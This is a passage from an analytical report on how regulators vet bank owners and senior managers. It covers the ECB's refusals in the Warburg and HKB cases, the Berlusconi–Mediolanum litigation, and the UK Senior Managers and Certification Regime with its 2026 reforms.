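YH also claimed that the ECB had assumed she depended on her husband because she was a woman. The judges would not consider discrimination as a separate complaint, because she had not said in her application what the prejudice was. They treated the rest of the claim as unfounded, given the specific facts about her finances. They did not discuss whether the standard of competence was discriminatory. Counting 16 years without paid work against an applicant will most affect people who gave up careers to raise children, most of whom are women.

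The court said that the competence finding alone was enough to sustain the ECB's conclusion on reputation, and that it was examining integrity only for completeness. However, the summary of the case in the monthly digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the reasoning about the husband at length and omits the separate ruling on competence. Supervisors and lawyers who read the digest may conclude that the reasoning about the husband decided the case.

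### Buyers who kept the seller close

The principle that a buyer's associates can count against them came from an earlier case, in which the associate was a business partner. Three people wanted to buy HKB Bank, a small German bank, from Socrates Capital, a Toronto company that held 81.6% of the bank's capital and 95.14% of its votes. The buyers notified BaFin in April and July 2020. In March 2022 the ECB refused approval on grounds of reputation, financial soundness, compliance with prudential requirements and money-laundering risk. The buyers and the seller sued, and in July 2024 the General Court (2024) dismissed their case, *PH and Others v ECB*.

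The buyers and Socrates Capital complained that, by the ECB's reasoning, nobody could ever buy the bank from Socrates Capital, because doing business with it would damage any buyer's reputation. The court found that the ECB's objection was narrower. The buyers planned to give the man who ultimately owned Socrates Capital a seat on the bank's advisory board and involve him in carrying out their business plan, so he would have kept a role at the bank after the sale.

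Both refusals rest on the concern that a person leaving a bank would keep his influence over it. The HKB buyers had chosen the association for business reasons and could have ended it by dropping one man from their plan. YH could hardly be expected to divorce her husband, but she could have proposed a structure without the voting agreement, or a holder for the golden share who did not depend on him for money. The court held that it was up to her to remove the ECB's doubts, if necessary by restructuring the transfer, and that her only offer had been the year of joint voting with a proxy. The ECB had considered this offer and found it inadequate because BaFin meant to keep both proxies voting in any case.

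The ECB gave her little help in finding an alternative, since it considered other ways of keeping the bank in the family to be outside the transfer she had notified. Her lawyers also argued that it could have approved the transfer with safeguards, but the court replied that she had identified no legal provision allowing conditional approval. That answer fits awkwardly with the ECB's practice of attaching conditions to some purchases. A US regulator in this position would be more likely to suggest its own terms, as commissioners do when they negotiate with an insurer's buyer.

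The HKB case also settled that competence is part of reputation. The buyers had a reasonable textual argument against this, since the directive requires "knowledge, skills and experience" only of managers and mentions only reputation for owners. The General Court reasoned that being of good repute means being worthy of esteem, which can depend on professional ability. It also cited the preamble to the 2007 directive, which refers to the buyer's integrity and professional competence. The preamble is the better argument, as most people would say that an honest amateur has a good reputation. YH's lawyers made the same objection in her case, and the judges rejected it in November 2025, citing the HKB judgment. An owner in the EU therefore needs some competence, which the international standards for insurers require only of managers.

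### What the refusal left in place

YH had two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency mentions no appeal in its entry on the dismissal, *CJEU Case T-366/23 / Judgment* (2025), but the entry covers only the General Court's ruling and so does not rule one out.

Warburg's group has shrunk. The sale of its mortgage bank took effect in June 2023. In June 2026 Rothschild & Co, an international financial group, announced that it was buying Marcard, Stein & Co, which would give it a German banking licence, according to finews.ch's *Rothschild & Co kauft Hamburger Privatbank* (2026). A buyer who acquires a licence this way has to go through the same procedure as YH.

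The ECB feared that transferring the golden share to YH would preserve her husband's influence, but its refusal left the share with him. He also kept his right to the profits, and the proxies he had appointed went on voting for the holding company. A review of buyers has no direct effect on an existing owner, a problem that also arose over Silvio Berlusconi's stake in Banca Mediolanum.

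## Berlusconi's stake in Banca Mediolanum

Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner who led four Italian governments, had held a large stake in Banca Mediolanum since 1996. After his conviction for tax fraud in 2013, Italian and European supervisors spent years trying to make him give up most of it. They failed because the ECB could oppose only an acquisition, and on 19 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that he had not acquired the stake, since he already owned it.

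### The conviction and the order to sell

Berlusconi held 61.21% of Fininvest, his family's holding company. Fininvest held 30.16% of Mediolanum, a listed financial company that owned all of Banca Mediolanum. His economic interest in the bank was therefore about 18%, but as Fininvest's majority owner he could direct the votes on the full 30.16%. A company belonging to Ennio Doris, who ran the bank, held another 26.5% of Mediolanum and had agreed with Fininvest to control the group jointly.

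On 1 August 2013, Italy's Court of Cassation made Berlusconi's conviction and four-year prison sentence final. He did community service instead because of his age, according to the Leiden Law Blog's *Berlusconi v. Bank of Italy*. Under an Italian decree of 1998, a bank shareholder who received a final sentence of a year or more for a tax offence was no longer considered to be of good repute. New legislation in March 2014 led the Bank of Italy to also assess the owners of financial holding companies such as Mediolanum.

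On 7 October 2014, the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest to sell all its Mediolanum shares above 9.99%, just below the level of a qualifying holding. A trust would handle the sale within 30 months of being set up. Until then, Fininvest could not vote the excess shares.

Fininvest at first prepared to comply. Its board instructed the managing director to end the agreement with Doris's company, the news site FIRSTonline reported. But Fininvest also went to court. A regional court ruled against it in June 2015, and in November the Bank of Italy gave it until 6 December to move the shares into a trust. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, suspended the order two days before the deadline.

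On 3 March 2016, the Council of State annulled the order, holding that the requirement of good repute applied only to stakes acquired in future (D'Angelo 2022, *La collaborazione amministrativa nella funzione di vigilanza (bancaria)*).

### How a merger became an acquisition

On 30 December 2015, while the case was pending, Banca Mediolanum absorbed its parent company, Mediolanum, whose shareholders received shares in the bank. Fininvest now owned 30.16% of the bank directly.

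The Bank of Italy and the ECB concluded that the merger and the Council of State's judgment had together given Fininvest and Berlusconi a new qualifying holding, which needed approval. In July 2016, the Bank of Italy gave Fininvest two weeks to apply. When Fininvest did not, the Bank opened a procedure itself and recommended refusal. Fininvest had three days to comment on the ECB's draft decision.

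The ECB opposed the acquisition on 25 October 2016 on the basis of reputation, one of the five criteria in EU law. Its main reason was Berlusconi's tax-fraud conviction, but it also cited other convictions and irregularities involving him and members of Fininvest's boards. In a statement the next day, Fininvest (2016) put the word "acquisition" in quotation marks and rejected the decision's legal basis.

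In early 2017, the Bank of Italy again ordered Fininvest to cut its stake to 9.99%, this time within 18 months. According to FIRSTonline, the Bank again suspended the voting rights on the excess shares and told Fininvest to stay out of shareholder agreements.

Fininvest asked the Council of State to stop the new procedure, arguing that it violated the March 2016 judgment. The Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether an Italian court could do so. In December 2018, the Court of Justice answered that only the EU courts could review an ECB refusal, including the steps a national supervisor took to prepare it. The Council of State, which had ruled for Fininvest in 2016, therefore could not enforce that judgment against the new procedure.

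### Two courts and the meaning of "acquisition"

The General Court (2022) upheld the ECB's refusal in May 2022. It reasoned that people can acquire shares without buying them, for example by swapping them in a merger. Fininvest's stake in the bank had changed from indirect to direct. In the court's view, this change of legal structure was an acquisition, even though the percentage had stayed the same. A narrower reading would let owners structure transactions to avoid the ECB's review.

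The General Court also found that, in effect, the Bank of Italy's 2014 order had reduced the stake to 9.99% and the Council of State's judgment had raised it back to 30.16%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fininvest v ECB and Others* (2024) rejected both arguments. Fininvest still owned all its shares in March 2016, because an order to sell shares does not itself transfer them. The 2014 order had only suspended some of its votes. When the Council of State annulled that order, it restored Fininvest's earlier position, with a holding the company had never lost.

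The judges pointed out that the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 treats direct and indirect holdings alike. The test is whether a holding gives its owner a particular level of control or influence over the bank. Removing a company from the middle of the chain had not changed the size of Fininvest's holding.

The directive did not apply to the original purchase. EU countries had until the end of 2013 to write its rules on acquisitions into national law, and those rules are not retroactive. Fininvest had acquired its stake in 1996. The Court of Justice concluded that Berlusconi had merely kept an old holding, so the ECB had no acquisition to oppose. The court therefore annulled the ECB's 2016 refusal.

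### What the judgment left undecided

ANSA's *Total victory says M.Berlusconi after EU Mediolanum ruling* (2024) quoted Marina Berlusconi, Silvio Berlusconi's daughter and Fininvest's chair, calling the victory "truly total". The court did not decide whether her father's conviction barred him from owning a large share of a bank. Once it had found that there was no acquisition, it did not need to examine his other complaints. Courthouse News' *After his death, Berlusconi wins long-running banking dispute* wrongly reported that the court had said the conviction did not bar him.

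The General Court had found that the conviction was enough on its own, because under Italian law a final sentence of that length for a tax offence automatically meant that Berlusconi lacked the required reputation, and the ECB had no discretion to decide otherwise. The judges considered this rule proportionate because it covered only final sentences for clearly defined offences. The Court of Justice set their judgment aside without ruling on this point.

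The 1998 decree made an exception for people who had been granted rehabilitation by a court, since rehabilitation ends the remaining legal effects of a conviction in Italian law. Berlusconi's lawyers argued that a Milan court had done the equivalent in April 2015, a year and a half before the ECB's refusal. The General Court did not consider the argument because they had raised it too late.

Nobody disputed that Berlusconi had obtained rehabilitation in 2018. The ECB told the Court of Justice that his appeal was therefore pointless, because he could have applied again. The judges disagreed, because the rehabilitation took effect only from 2018, whereas an annulment would cancel the refusal from the start. Berlusconi died in June 2023 and his five children continued the case, but no supervisor will now have to decide whether he was fit to own the stake.

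### Settled rights and an owner nobody had vetted

Critics of the outcome disagree with both courts. According to *Misunderstanding the Legal Framework applicable to the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, an article in the *European Business Law Review*, the ECB's refusal would have survived the appeal if the General Court had assessed the facts correctly. But the factual mistake does not fully explain the result, because the Court of Justice also rejected the view that a change of legal structure can be an acquisition. That view would have been enough to uphold the refusal, whatever the effect of the 2014 order.

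The article's criticism of the reasoning on retroactivity is stronger. European law had contained prudential requirements of this kind since 1989, seven years before Fininvest acquired its stake, so the 2013 directive did not introduce the idea. The European Commission, which supported the ECB in court, also said that no supervisor had assessed the holding. If so, Berlusconi escaped review under the newer rules because his purchase predated them, even though he had never passed a review under the earlier ones.

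Nogueira (2025), in *The Berlusconi Case Round N°2*, defends the judgment as a triumph for legal certainty. The directive requires a buyer to give notice when its holding reaches 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%, or when the bank becomes its subsidiary. A shareholder who crosses none of these thresholds has no reason to expect a review. Fininvest had complained that the phrase "alteration of the legal structure" had no defined meaning in EU law. Under the General Court's approach, a company could have put a long-held stake at risk by removing a redundant holding company.

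Nogueira also argues that reviewing such reorganisations achieves little, because the shareholder already met the same criteria when it acquired the stake. That is a good argument about most owners, but on the Commission's account it did not apply to Fininvest.

Owners have a further interest in settled rights because buyers can offer less when they know a shareholder must sell by a certain date. Fininvest told the General Court that making it sell amounted to expropriation. The court held that the obligation to sell came from Italian law, not the ECB's decision, so it did not consider whether losing two-thirds of the stake was a proportionate response to the owner's tax fraud.

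The ECB's approach would also have made the result depend on chance. If Mediolanum had never merged with its subsidiary, the ECB would have had no transaction to examine, yet Berlusconi would have had the same conviction and the same influence over the bank.

### What supervisors can do about an owner who becomes unfit

EU law gives supervisors some powers over existing owners. Under Article 26 of the Capital Requirements Directive, they must act if a large shareholder's influence is likely to harm the sound and prudent management of a bank. They can issue injunctions, impose penalties or suspend the shareholder's votes. A likelihood of harm may be hard to show if the shareholder's offence had nothing to do with banking. If someone acquires a holding despite the supervisor's refusal, national law must provide for suspending the votes or cancelling any already cast.

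Suspending votes is quick and leaves the owner's property intact, but it shifts power to the other shareholders. At Mediolanum, the 2014 order suspended votes on 20.17% of the shares. If only the remaining votes counted, Fininvest's 9.99% stake would have carried about 12.5% of them, and the 26.5% held by Doris's company about 33%. An unfit owner with a friendly co-shareholder might still get his way, which is a good reason to ban shareholder agreements too, as the Bank of Italy did in 2017. An unfit owner also continues to receive dividends.

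A forced sale would end the owner's influence, but supervisors need a basis for it in national law. A sale also takes time, during which the owner can go to court. Fininvest still had all its shares 17 months after the first order.

The most drastic measure is to withdraw the bank's licence. The ECB did this to Pilatus Bank, in Malta, because its only shareholder no longer met the suitability criteria. American authorities had arrested the shareholder in 2018 on charges of breaching sanctions against Iran. After the arrest, customers asked to withdraw more than 40% of deposits, and the bank lost its main borrower and the correspondent bank through which it dealt with other banks. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

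The General Court upheld the withdrawal in 2022, according to A&O Shearman's *EU General Court holds that indictment of a controlling shareholder may justify...* (2022). The court held that a person's good repute depends partly on how others see their conduct. An indictment can be sufficient when combined with specific evidence of lost public confidence, but not by itself.

EU law therefore does require a form of continuing suitability, because a bank can lose its licence if a controlling owner stops being suitable. But closing a bank like Mediolanum to remove a 30% shareholder would also hurt its customers, its staff and the investors who hold the other 70%. A supervisor is unlikely to use this power unless the bank is already in serious trouble.

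Suppose the ECB approves Anna Keller's purchase of 12% of a bank, and five years later a court convicts her of fraud. If she buys no more shares, she has no notice to file. She could even increase her stake to just under 20% without triggering another review, provided the extra shares did not make the bank her subsidiary. As with Greg Lindberg's insurers, a review at the time of purchase cannot catch what the owner does later, even though the law that gives the ECB its powers calls the review of new owners an "indispensable tool" for ensuring that owners remain suitable.

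The Italian decree of 1998 came closer to a continuing test. It barred anyone with a listed conviction from voting the part of a bank holding above 5%. It exempted existing shareholders from its new conditions only for events before it took effect, so a conviction in 2013 would not have been exempt. Berlusconi's lawyers argued in the General Court that the decree restricted only voting, not the acquisition of shares. On that reading, a convicted owner could keep his shares but lose most of his votes, and no one would have to decide whether a merger was an acquisition.

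To reach such owners, a law would have to let supervisors act when an owner is convicted, even if no shares change hands. It would also have to say that it covers existing stakes, because the Council of State and the Court of Justice both read the rules before them as applying only to later acquisitions.

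## The UK senior managers regime

The Warburg and Berlusconi cases concerned bank owners. The United Kingdom vets owners too, but it has paid unusual attention to the people who run banks, since 2016 under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament created the regime because the earlier approval system had let in weak candidates and made it hard to hold any of them responsible.

### The approval of Paul Flowers

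In 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the main British financial regulator, approved Paul Flowers as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Flowers was a Methodist minister and Labour councillor who had worked in a bank for about four years after leaving school. He had risen through the elected bodies of the Co-operative Group, the customer-owned business that owned the bank, to become the group's deputy chair.

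FSA officials interviewed Flowers and knew he had little experience in finance. They accepted him on the understanding that the bank would also have two deputy chairs with financial experience. This had some logic, since a chair leads the board and does not run the bank from day to day, and a customer-owned group could reasonably want an elected member in the post. But the deputies could make up for his inexperience only if he recognised when he needed their help.

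In June 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers left. That November, in answer to a question from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, he put the bank's total assets at £3 billion. They were about £47 billion. Later that month a newspaper published a video that appeared to show him buying illegal drugs, and in 2014 he pleaded guilty to possessing them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two bodies that had replaced the FSA, banned him from the industry in 2018. It cited his use of a work phone to call sex chat lines and a work email account to discuss drugs.

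The FSA had no easy way to learn about Flowers's drug use before it approved him, but it could see his inexperience from his application. The test in force in 2010 already covered competence, so the FSA could have refused him without new powers. A better chair might not have saved the bank, though. Sir Christopher Kelly, who led an independent review, traced much of the capital shortfall to bad property loans that the bank took on when it merged with the Britannia building society in 2009, before Flowers became chair.

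### What the parliamentary commission found

The main criticism of the old system came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers led by the Conservative Andrew Tyrie. Parliament set it up in 2012, after banks had admitted rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission published its final report, *Changing Banking for Good*, in June 2013, five months before Flowers gave his evidence, so its criticism was not based on his case.

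Under the approved-persons rules, the regulator vetted thousands of people when they took up certain posts. The commission concluded that this gave a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". No record showed which decisions an approved person was responsible for. When a bank failed, each director could say that the board had decided collectively or that subordinates had not told them about the problem.

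HBOS, a large bank rescued in 2008, was the commission's clearest example. By 2013 the FSA had punished only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. The regulator also had difficulty proving its cases. In 2012 a tribunal overturned a £100,000 fine on John Pottage, who had run the British wealth-management business of UBS, a Swiss bank. The FSA had argued that he should have ordered a full review of the firm's controls sooner, but the tribunal found that it had not shown that he had acted unreasonably.

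The commission proposed assigning every important responsibility to a named senior person, and making that person prove they had acted properly if things went wrong. Parliament put both ideas into a 2013 act. After banks objected that the reversed burden of proof would deter good candidates and treat managers as guilty until proven innocent, the government abandoned it before it took effect. The regulators must therefore still prove their case, as the FSA failed to do against Pottage, but they now have a document setting out what the manager was responsible for.

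### How a manager gets approved

The regime began with banks in March 2016, reached insurers in 2018 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Two regulators run it. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large insurers. Firms supervised by both are called dual-regulated.

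A British bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints a chief risk officer, because the post is a senior management function. The other posts that need pre-approval include the chief executive, the finance director, the chair, the heads of the main board committees, the heads of internal audit and compliance, and executives who run a large business line. An ordinary non-executive director who chairs neither the board nor a committee does not need pre-approval, but the bank must tell the regulators about the appointment.

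The bank must first judge Keller's fitness itself. It checks her criminal record and asks her employers from the past six years for references. It then applies to the PRA, which needs the FCA's consent to approve her. The regulators can interview her and have three months by law to decide. They assess her honesty, integrity and reputation, her competence, and her financial soundness, which for a manager concerns matters such as unpaid court debts or bankruptcy.

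References can miss misconduct when a manager resigns before her employer finishes investigating her. New FCA guidance tells the former employer to consider mentioning suspected misconduct if it is material and properly grounded, but not to pass on mere suspicion, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW. An employer that fears a lawsuit may well decide that its evidence is too weak to mention.

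Keller's application must include a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will be accountable for. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities, such as the bank's defences against financial crime, which the bank must allocate among its senior managers. The bank keeps a map of how all these duties fit together, so that it is easy to see any gaps between managers' duties. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) gives banks detailed guidance on these documents and on judging fitness.

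### Reasonable steps

Under the duty of responsibility, the regulators can take action against Keller personally if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in the area she manages. They must show that she was responsible for that area when the breach happened, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. If she had set up sensible controls, followed up warnings and kept a record of both, a rogue employee's fraud would not by itself mean she had breached this duty.

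The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, shows what "reasonable" can mean. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Sabis, a company in the same group as TSB, had built the system with many subcontractors. The PRA found in 2023 that Abarca had not made sure TSB kept reassessing whether Sabis could do the job, and had relied on inadequate assurances that Sabis was ready. It fined him £81,620. It did not accuse him of dishonesty, and a check on his character before his appointment would have found nothing relevant.

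He breached a conduct rule, one of the basic standards that the regulators set for people in finance. Most employees must follow the individual conduct rules, which require integrity, due skill and care, openness with regulators, and fair treatment of customers, among other things. Senior managers must follow four more. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, to make sure it complies with regulation, and to delegate only to suitable people whom they then oversee. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

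### The staff whom firms certify

Some employees below senior manager level, such as traders, mortgage advisers and their managers, could still do serious harm. Their firm, rather than the regulators, must certify each of them as fit and proper on appointment and again every year. About 139,000 people hold these certificates and together perform about 261,000 certified functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

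Certification transfers the judgement of whether staff are fit and proper from the regulator to the employer. The employer sees an adviser's work all year, while the regulator sees almost none of it. But the employer also profits when a trader breaks the rules and is not caught. One senior manager must be accountable for the firm's certification process, and this personal liability is supposed to offset the temptation to certify such a trader.

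Many firms found annual certification repetitive. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), some firms that responded to a 2025 government consultation said that the process involved thousands of individual assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought that certification spread a sense of personal accountability to staff below the top level.

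### Approving owners

Owners go through a separate procedure from senior managers. The British rules for owners come from the EU rules that the ECB applied at Warburg, and they remained in force after the UK left the EU. They have the same thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the regulator has the same 60 working days to decide. Buying a stake that crosses a threshold without first notifying the regulator is a criminal offence.

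In November 2024 the two regulators each published guidance on how they assess buyers. The PRA's guidance, SS10/24, explains how it decides whether an investor with less than 10% has significant influence. Besides the board seats and vetoes that the ECB considers, the PRA checks the minutes to see whether the board almost always follows the investor's recommendations. It also considers dealings that could affect how the firm is run, for instance if the investor owns intellectual property that the firm uses or supplies an important service to it.

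The guidance uses a chain of companies to show who counts as a controller. Suppose a holding company owns all of a bank, and an investment firm has 10% of the holding company's votes. The investment firm has a parent, which has a parent of its own. The investment firm and both parents are controllers of the bank, and the PRA treats each as having the full 10%. If each parent owned 51% of the company below it, the top company would have an economic interest of only about 2.6% in the bank (51% of 51% of 10%), but it would still need approval. Someone with 20% of the top company would not need approval, provided they had no other means of controlling that company or influencing the bank.

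The PRA can approve a buyer subject to conditions, and SS10/24 has a chapter on when it will do so. YH's lawyers could identify no such power in the Warburg case. In Britain she could at least have asked for conditions, such as a ban on voting with her husband, though the PRA might have doubted that it could enforce them.

A buyer who is turned down can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that hears the evidence afresh. If the tribunal disagrees with the refusal, it normally sends the decision back to the regulator with its findings rather than approving the buyer itself.

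Some owners need approval as managers too. The PRA has long required this of people in a parent company who significantly influence a bank's day-to-day management. HFW reports that in April 2026 the PRA extended the requirement to controllers and their representatives, whatever the group's structure. An investor who owns 15% and only votes at annual meetings needs approval as an owner. If the same investor starts directing the bank's lending, he also becomes a senior manager, with a statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps. This partly closes the gap that Greg Lindberg exploited, since his power over his insurers did not depend on holding an executive post in them.

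### Jes Staley's letter

Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager whom the regulators punished under the regime. He had taken the job in December 2015, three months before the regime began, and his existing approval carried over. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising one of his recruits, although Barclays was supposed to protect whistleblowers. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

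The second case concerned Staley's friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution. Staley had dealt with him for years while working at JPMorgan. Epstein died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking, and that month the FCA asked Barclays how its board had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in the relationship.

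Barclays replied in October 2019 with a letter, signed by its chair, stating that Staley did not have a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact had been well before he joined the bank. Others drafted the letter, but Staley saw it before it was sent and did not correct it. The FCA later received his old emails. In one he described Epstein as among his most cherished friends, and the two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment.

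Staley stepped down in November 2021, after the regulators showed him and Barclays their preliminary conclusions. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. It argued that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter, and so had failed to act with integrity and to be open with his regulator. It did not claim that he had known of Epstein's crimes.

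Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, where he argued that the letter was not misleading when read as an answer to the FCA's question, which had been about impropriety. He and the chair of Barclays gave evidence in early 2025. In June the tribunal upheld the ban, finding that he had acted without integrity, but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

If the FCA had asked about Epstein in 2015, it might have received the same kind of answer. As with BCCI's nominees, the person with the most to lose was also the main source of information. The rules on conduct after approval were more useful, because they made a misleading answer an offence in itself. The FCA did not have to prove that the friendship made Staley a worse banker, which would have been much harder. It could prove that the letter was misleading, but only because a former employer had kept his emails.

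The case also shows how much regulators depend on a firm's board. The chair of Barclays signed the letter in good faith, relying on what his chief executive had told colleagues. Barclays had the duty and the opportunity to question Staley more closely, but it also had an interest in believing him.

### Whether the regime changed behaviour

In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Managers described keeping better records of their decisions and asking more questions about work they had delegated. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes the regime as "widely hailed as a success" on accountability, governance and culture. Regulators elsewhere, including in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, have adopted versions of it.

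Most of this evidence is opinion, some of it given by firms to the supervisor whose rules they were assessing. Better records could mean that managers take more care, or that they expect to need a defence. A stronger test would compare how misconduct or losses changed after 2016 at firms in the regime and at similar firms outside it. That is difficult because almost every British bank joined on the same day, and regulators also raised capital requirements and restricted bonuses around that time.

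The regulators have brought few public cases against senior managers for the way they ran their part of a firm, but this does not settle whether the regime works either. Supporters can argue that managers now behave better because they know what they are answerable for, and critics can argue that the threat is weak because the regulators rarely carry it out. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a firm that expects one can withdraw its candidate, just as American applicants for a bank charter often withdraw before a refusal.

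The evidence that the regime imposes costs is clearer. The FCA estimates that its latest proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on complying, which implies that they now spend about £430 million a year. Several firms told the Treasury that the prospect of personal liability put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. Those candidates may have included good managers as well as people the regime was meant to discourage.

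### The reforms of 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's *PS12/26*, both published on 22 April 2026, made changes that the regulators' existing powers allowed. The Treasury's consultation response, published the same day, set out the changes that would need an act of Parliament.

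Most of the first changes were administrative. Firms can now report changes to a manager's responsibilities every six months and hold fewer overlapping certificates, which removes about 15% of certified roles. A more significant change affects temporary appointments. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone can fill in for 12 weeks without approval. Until April, the firm had to get a permanent successor approved within those 12 weeks. Now it only has to apply in that time, and the candidate can carry on until the regulators decide.

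Suppose the bank's chief risk officer resigns without warning on 1 March and Keller steps in the same day. The bank applies for her approval on 24 May, at the end of the 12 weeks, and the regulators take their full three months. She could be in charge of the bank's risks for almost six months before they decide. The conduct rules for senior managers would apply to her throughout, so the regulators could punish her for breaking them, but they would not have checked her before she started.

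Such long waits are now unusual. In its latest quarterly figures, published in April, the FCA (2026) reported that it decided 99.7% of applications within three months and 94.7% within two. The PRA decided all of its applications within three months and 98% within two. The government wants to make two months the legal limit. The regulators already come close to meeting that limit, so the change would probably make little difference to most firms, though it would leave less time to assess the few candidates with complicated histories.

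The larger changes concern who does the vetting. On 22 October the two regulators opened consultations on the second phase, which EconoTimes summarises. The main differences would be these:

| | Rule in late 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical senior posts | Regulator approves before the appointment | No change |
| Some other senior posts at dual-regulated firms and the largest FCA-only firms | Regulator approves before the appointment | Firm vets the candidate and notifies the regulator |
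| Staff below senior managers who could do serious harm | Firm certifies them every year | Firm remains responsible for their suitability, without a formal certificate |

The Treasury left the regulators to choose which posts would move to notification. Firms had asked the regulators to concentrate on a smaller set of the most senior positions and to use notification where the risks are lower. A manager who started after a notification would have the same duties as one with pre-approval. The regulators could still require pre-approval at a particular firm, for instance if they distrusted its judgement.

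Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation feared that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from group headquarters, and that the regulators would lose track of how often managers were leaving. Lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA accepts that it would have less information and fewer means of prevention, and that this raises risk. It relies on firms' continuing duties and managers' personal liability as safeguards. Many in the industry want the change sooner, including the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, according to Recamara (2026), *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*.

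The best-known British cases give only limited support to either side. The regulator could have used pre-approval to stop Flowers, whose own group had put him forward, but it did not. Staley and Abarca broke rules after taking up their posts, and those rules would still apply if notification replaced pre-approval. The argument for an outside check is stronger where a firm has a reason to overlook a candidate's faults, as it may with a dominant owner's relative or a trader who has made it a lot of money. Under the proposals, regulators could keep pre-approval for such cases, but they would first have to identify them.

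Ministers included the necessary powers in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which they introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Lords passed it to the Commons in September, and it was still under consideration there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Firms have until 22 January 2027 to comment on the regulators' proposals. The FCA hopes to settle its rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them in during the second, if Parliament has passed the bill. Until then, every senior manager still needs pre-approval, and firms must still certify other staff who require it every year.

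## What the tests detect and what they miss

British regulators put much of their effort into vetting managers, whereas the American and European regulators who dealt with First American, Anbang and Warburg were vetting buyers. The table compares the main tests. British rules for owners closely resemble those in the EU column.

| | US banks | US insurers | EU banks | UK senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
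| Trigger | 25% of a class of votes, or often 10% | 10% of votes, or less if the commissioner finds control | 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%, or significant influence | Appointment to a senior post |
| Criteria | Competence, experience, integrity, finances, competition, risk to the insurance fund | Competence, experience, integrity, finances, competition, plans for the insurer | Reputation, finances, new managers, the bank's soundness, money laundering | Honesty, competence, financial soundness |
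| Main evidence | Five-year history, fingerprints, legal proceedings, source of funds | Sworn statement, ten years of convictions, accounts, source of funds | Criminal records, sanctions, associates, source of funds | Criminal record, six years of references, unpaid debts |
| Time limit | 60 days, up to 180 with extensions | Varies by state | 60 working days, plus a pause | Three months |
| If the regulator stays silent | Purchase can go ahead | Purchase cannot go ahead | Purchase can go ahead | Appointment cannot go ahead, except as temporary cover |
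| Power over people already in place | Little under the 1978 act, unless the owner skipped the notice | Control of deals with the owner's companies, receivership | Suspending votes, withdrawing the licence | Fines and bans for breaking conduct rules |

The regimes differ most in how they treat people after approval. British regulators can punish a senior manager for what he does in the job, but an approved owner usually faces no second review unless he buys more shares.

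### What regulators look at

All four tests rely mainly on documents about a person's past. The EU's *Joint Guidelines on the prudential assessment of acquisitions* (2016), which the ECB applied at Warburg, leave supervisors some choice of evidence, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked 30 supervisory authorities, including the ECB, what they used. Besides the usual convictions, sanctions and dismissals, evidence that a buyer lacked integrity could include settlements, credible press reports, a series of minor incidents, and evasive behaviour during the review (EBA, 2021). To judge competence, the authorities looked at CVs and past business results and spoke to former employers.

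None of the items on the list measures personality. Evasive behaviour is the only one that supervisors observe themselves, and they learn of the others after a court, an employer, a journalist or another regulator has noticed something. A buyer whose victims settled privately, or who comes from a country where courts seldom convict the rich, can therefore have as clean a record as an honest buyer.

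Supervisors can check more for themselves when they look at the buyer's money. BCCI's nominees were approved in 1981 because nobody traced the funds to their source. According to the EBA, a large majority of authorities now examine both the business that generated the money and the paper trail from that business to the purchase, but with varying thoroughness, and several do not check properly for gaps in the trail. One authority said it had the resources for only a basic check on money laundering, and another had no method for opposing a purchase on that ground. Only one authority had opposed a purchase for that reason in the two years under review.

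The EBA concluded that every authority except Denmark's and Romania's largely or fully applied the guidelines. It based this on the authorities' own answers to a questionnaire, which a committee of reviewers then challenged. One authority had claimed full compliance although it had adopted the guidelines only a week before the review period ended.

### Few refusals and many withdrawals

Many notices are routine. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) allowed several family trusts in Arkansas to join a family group acting in concert so they could keep their shares in the company that owns Farmers Bank & Trust in Magnolia. A regulator would expect to approve nearly all such notices.

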